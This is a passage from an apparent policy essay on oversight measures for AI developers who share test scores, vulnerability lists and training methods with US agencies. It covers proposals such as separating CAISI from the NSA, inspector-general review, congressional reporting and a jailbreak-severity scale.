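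Separating testers from offensive units would make CAISI easier to trust. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the part of the NSA that protected government systems into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive staff in 2016, reasoning that each side benefited from the other's knowledge. A workable compromise is to let NSA specialists help design CAISI's tests but not take the results back to the NSA for use in operations without the developer's written consent. CAISI would also need some separation from the Commerce Department's export-control staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Congress could go further and fund an independent testing authority.

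Inspectors general can read classified files and question staff, which journalists and most courts cannot do. Their independence has been less secure since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate those dismissed. An inspector general is still the best person to check whether an agency kept a promise about how it would use a document.

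Reports to Congress would do more to prevent an arbitrary order. A law could require officials to send the responsible committees their evidence and legal reasoning within a few days of restricting a model, and to publish a yearly count of restrictions. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. But members who learn of a problem in a classified briefing can be unable to describe it publicly, and only a few members may be briefed.

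Delayed publication suits findings that become safer to release with time. CERT/CC normally publishes software flaws 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists, which keeps pressure on the maker to fix them. A similar deadline would work for most test scores. Setting one for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous would be reckless, although officials could still publish that they were withholding something and when they would review that decision.

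Agreed standards for evidence would help with all of this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the June order rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to find and to turn into an attack. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on added ability, and officials who disagreed would have had to explain why. Companies should not set the final scale alone, because they would benefit from a lenient one.

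Parallel sharing is the easiest remedy for a developer to start on its own. A second evaluator can contradict an agency that exaggerates or ignores a danger. Parallel sharing did not protect Fable, whose safeguards UK AISI and several private organisations had tested before launch. An ally may also lose access when a second opinion matters most, as British testers did when the June order barred all foreign nationals. A developer should therefore get the second evaluation before a dispute begins and let the evaluator keep its results. Developers cannot share classified or nuclear weapons information this way.

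If Congress adopted only two of these measures, independent testers and prompt reports to its committees would probably do the most good. They would leave the specialist agencies in place but make it harder for anyone to act on the agencies' findings in secret.

### Precautions for the three documents

In the worked case, Document A (the test scores) is the most likely to lead to restrictions on the developer. Before sending it to the NSA, the developer should have UK AISI or a private evaluator test the model and keep dated results. The document should compare the model with others already on the market, since that comparison was central to the dispute over Fable. The developer should also give officials the name of someone who can pause the release at any hour, because Anthropic had only 90 minutes to respond.

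Document B, the list of unpatched flaws, is the most useful to an offensive cyber unit. After warning the software makers, the developer should tell every agency about the warning, so that none expects to keep the flaws secret for its own use.

Document C, the training method, could give the government a lasting ability of its own, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would not apply to the document. If NSA specialists need to read it at the developer's offices, the developer should first get a written promise that nobody will use it to train a government model or support an operation. The developer could not easily detect a breach, so it should also ask the NSA's inspector general to review compliance after a year.
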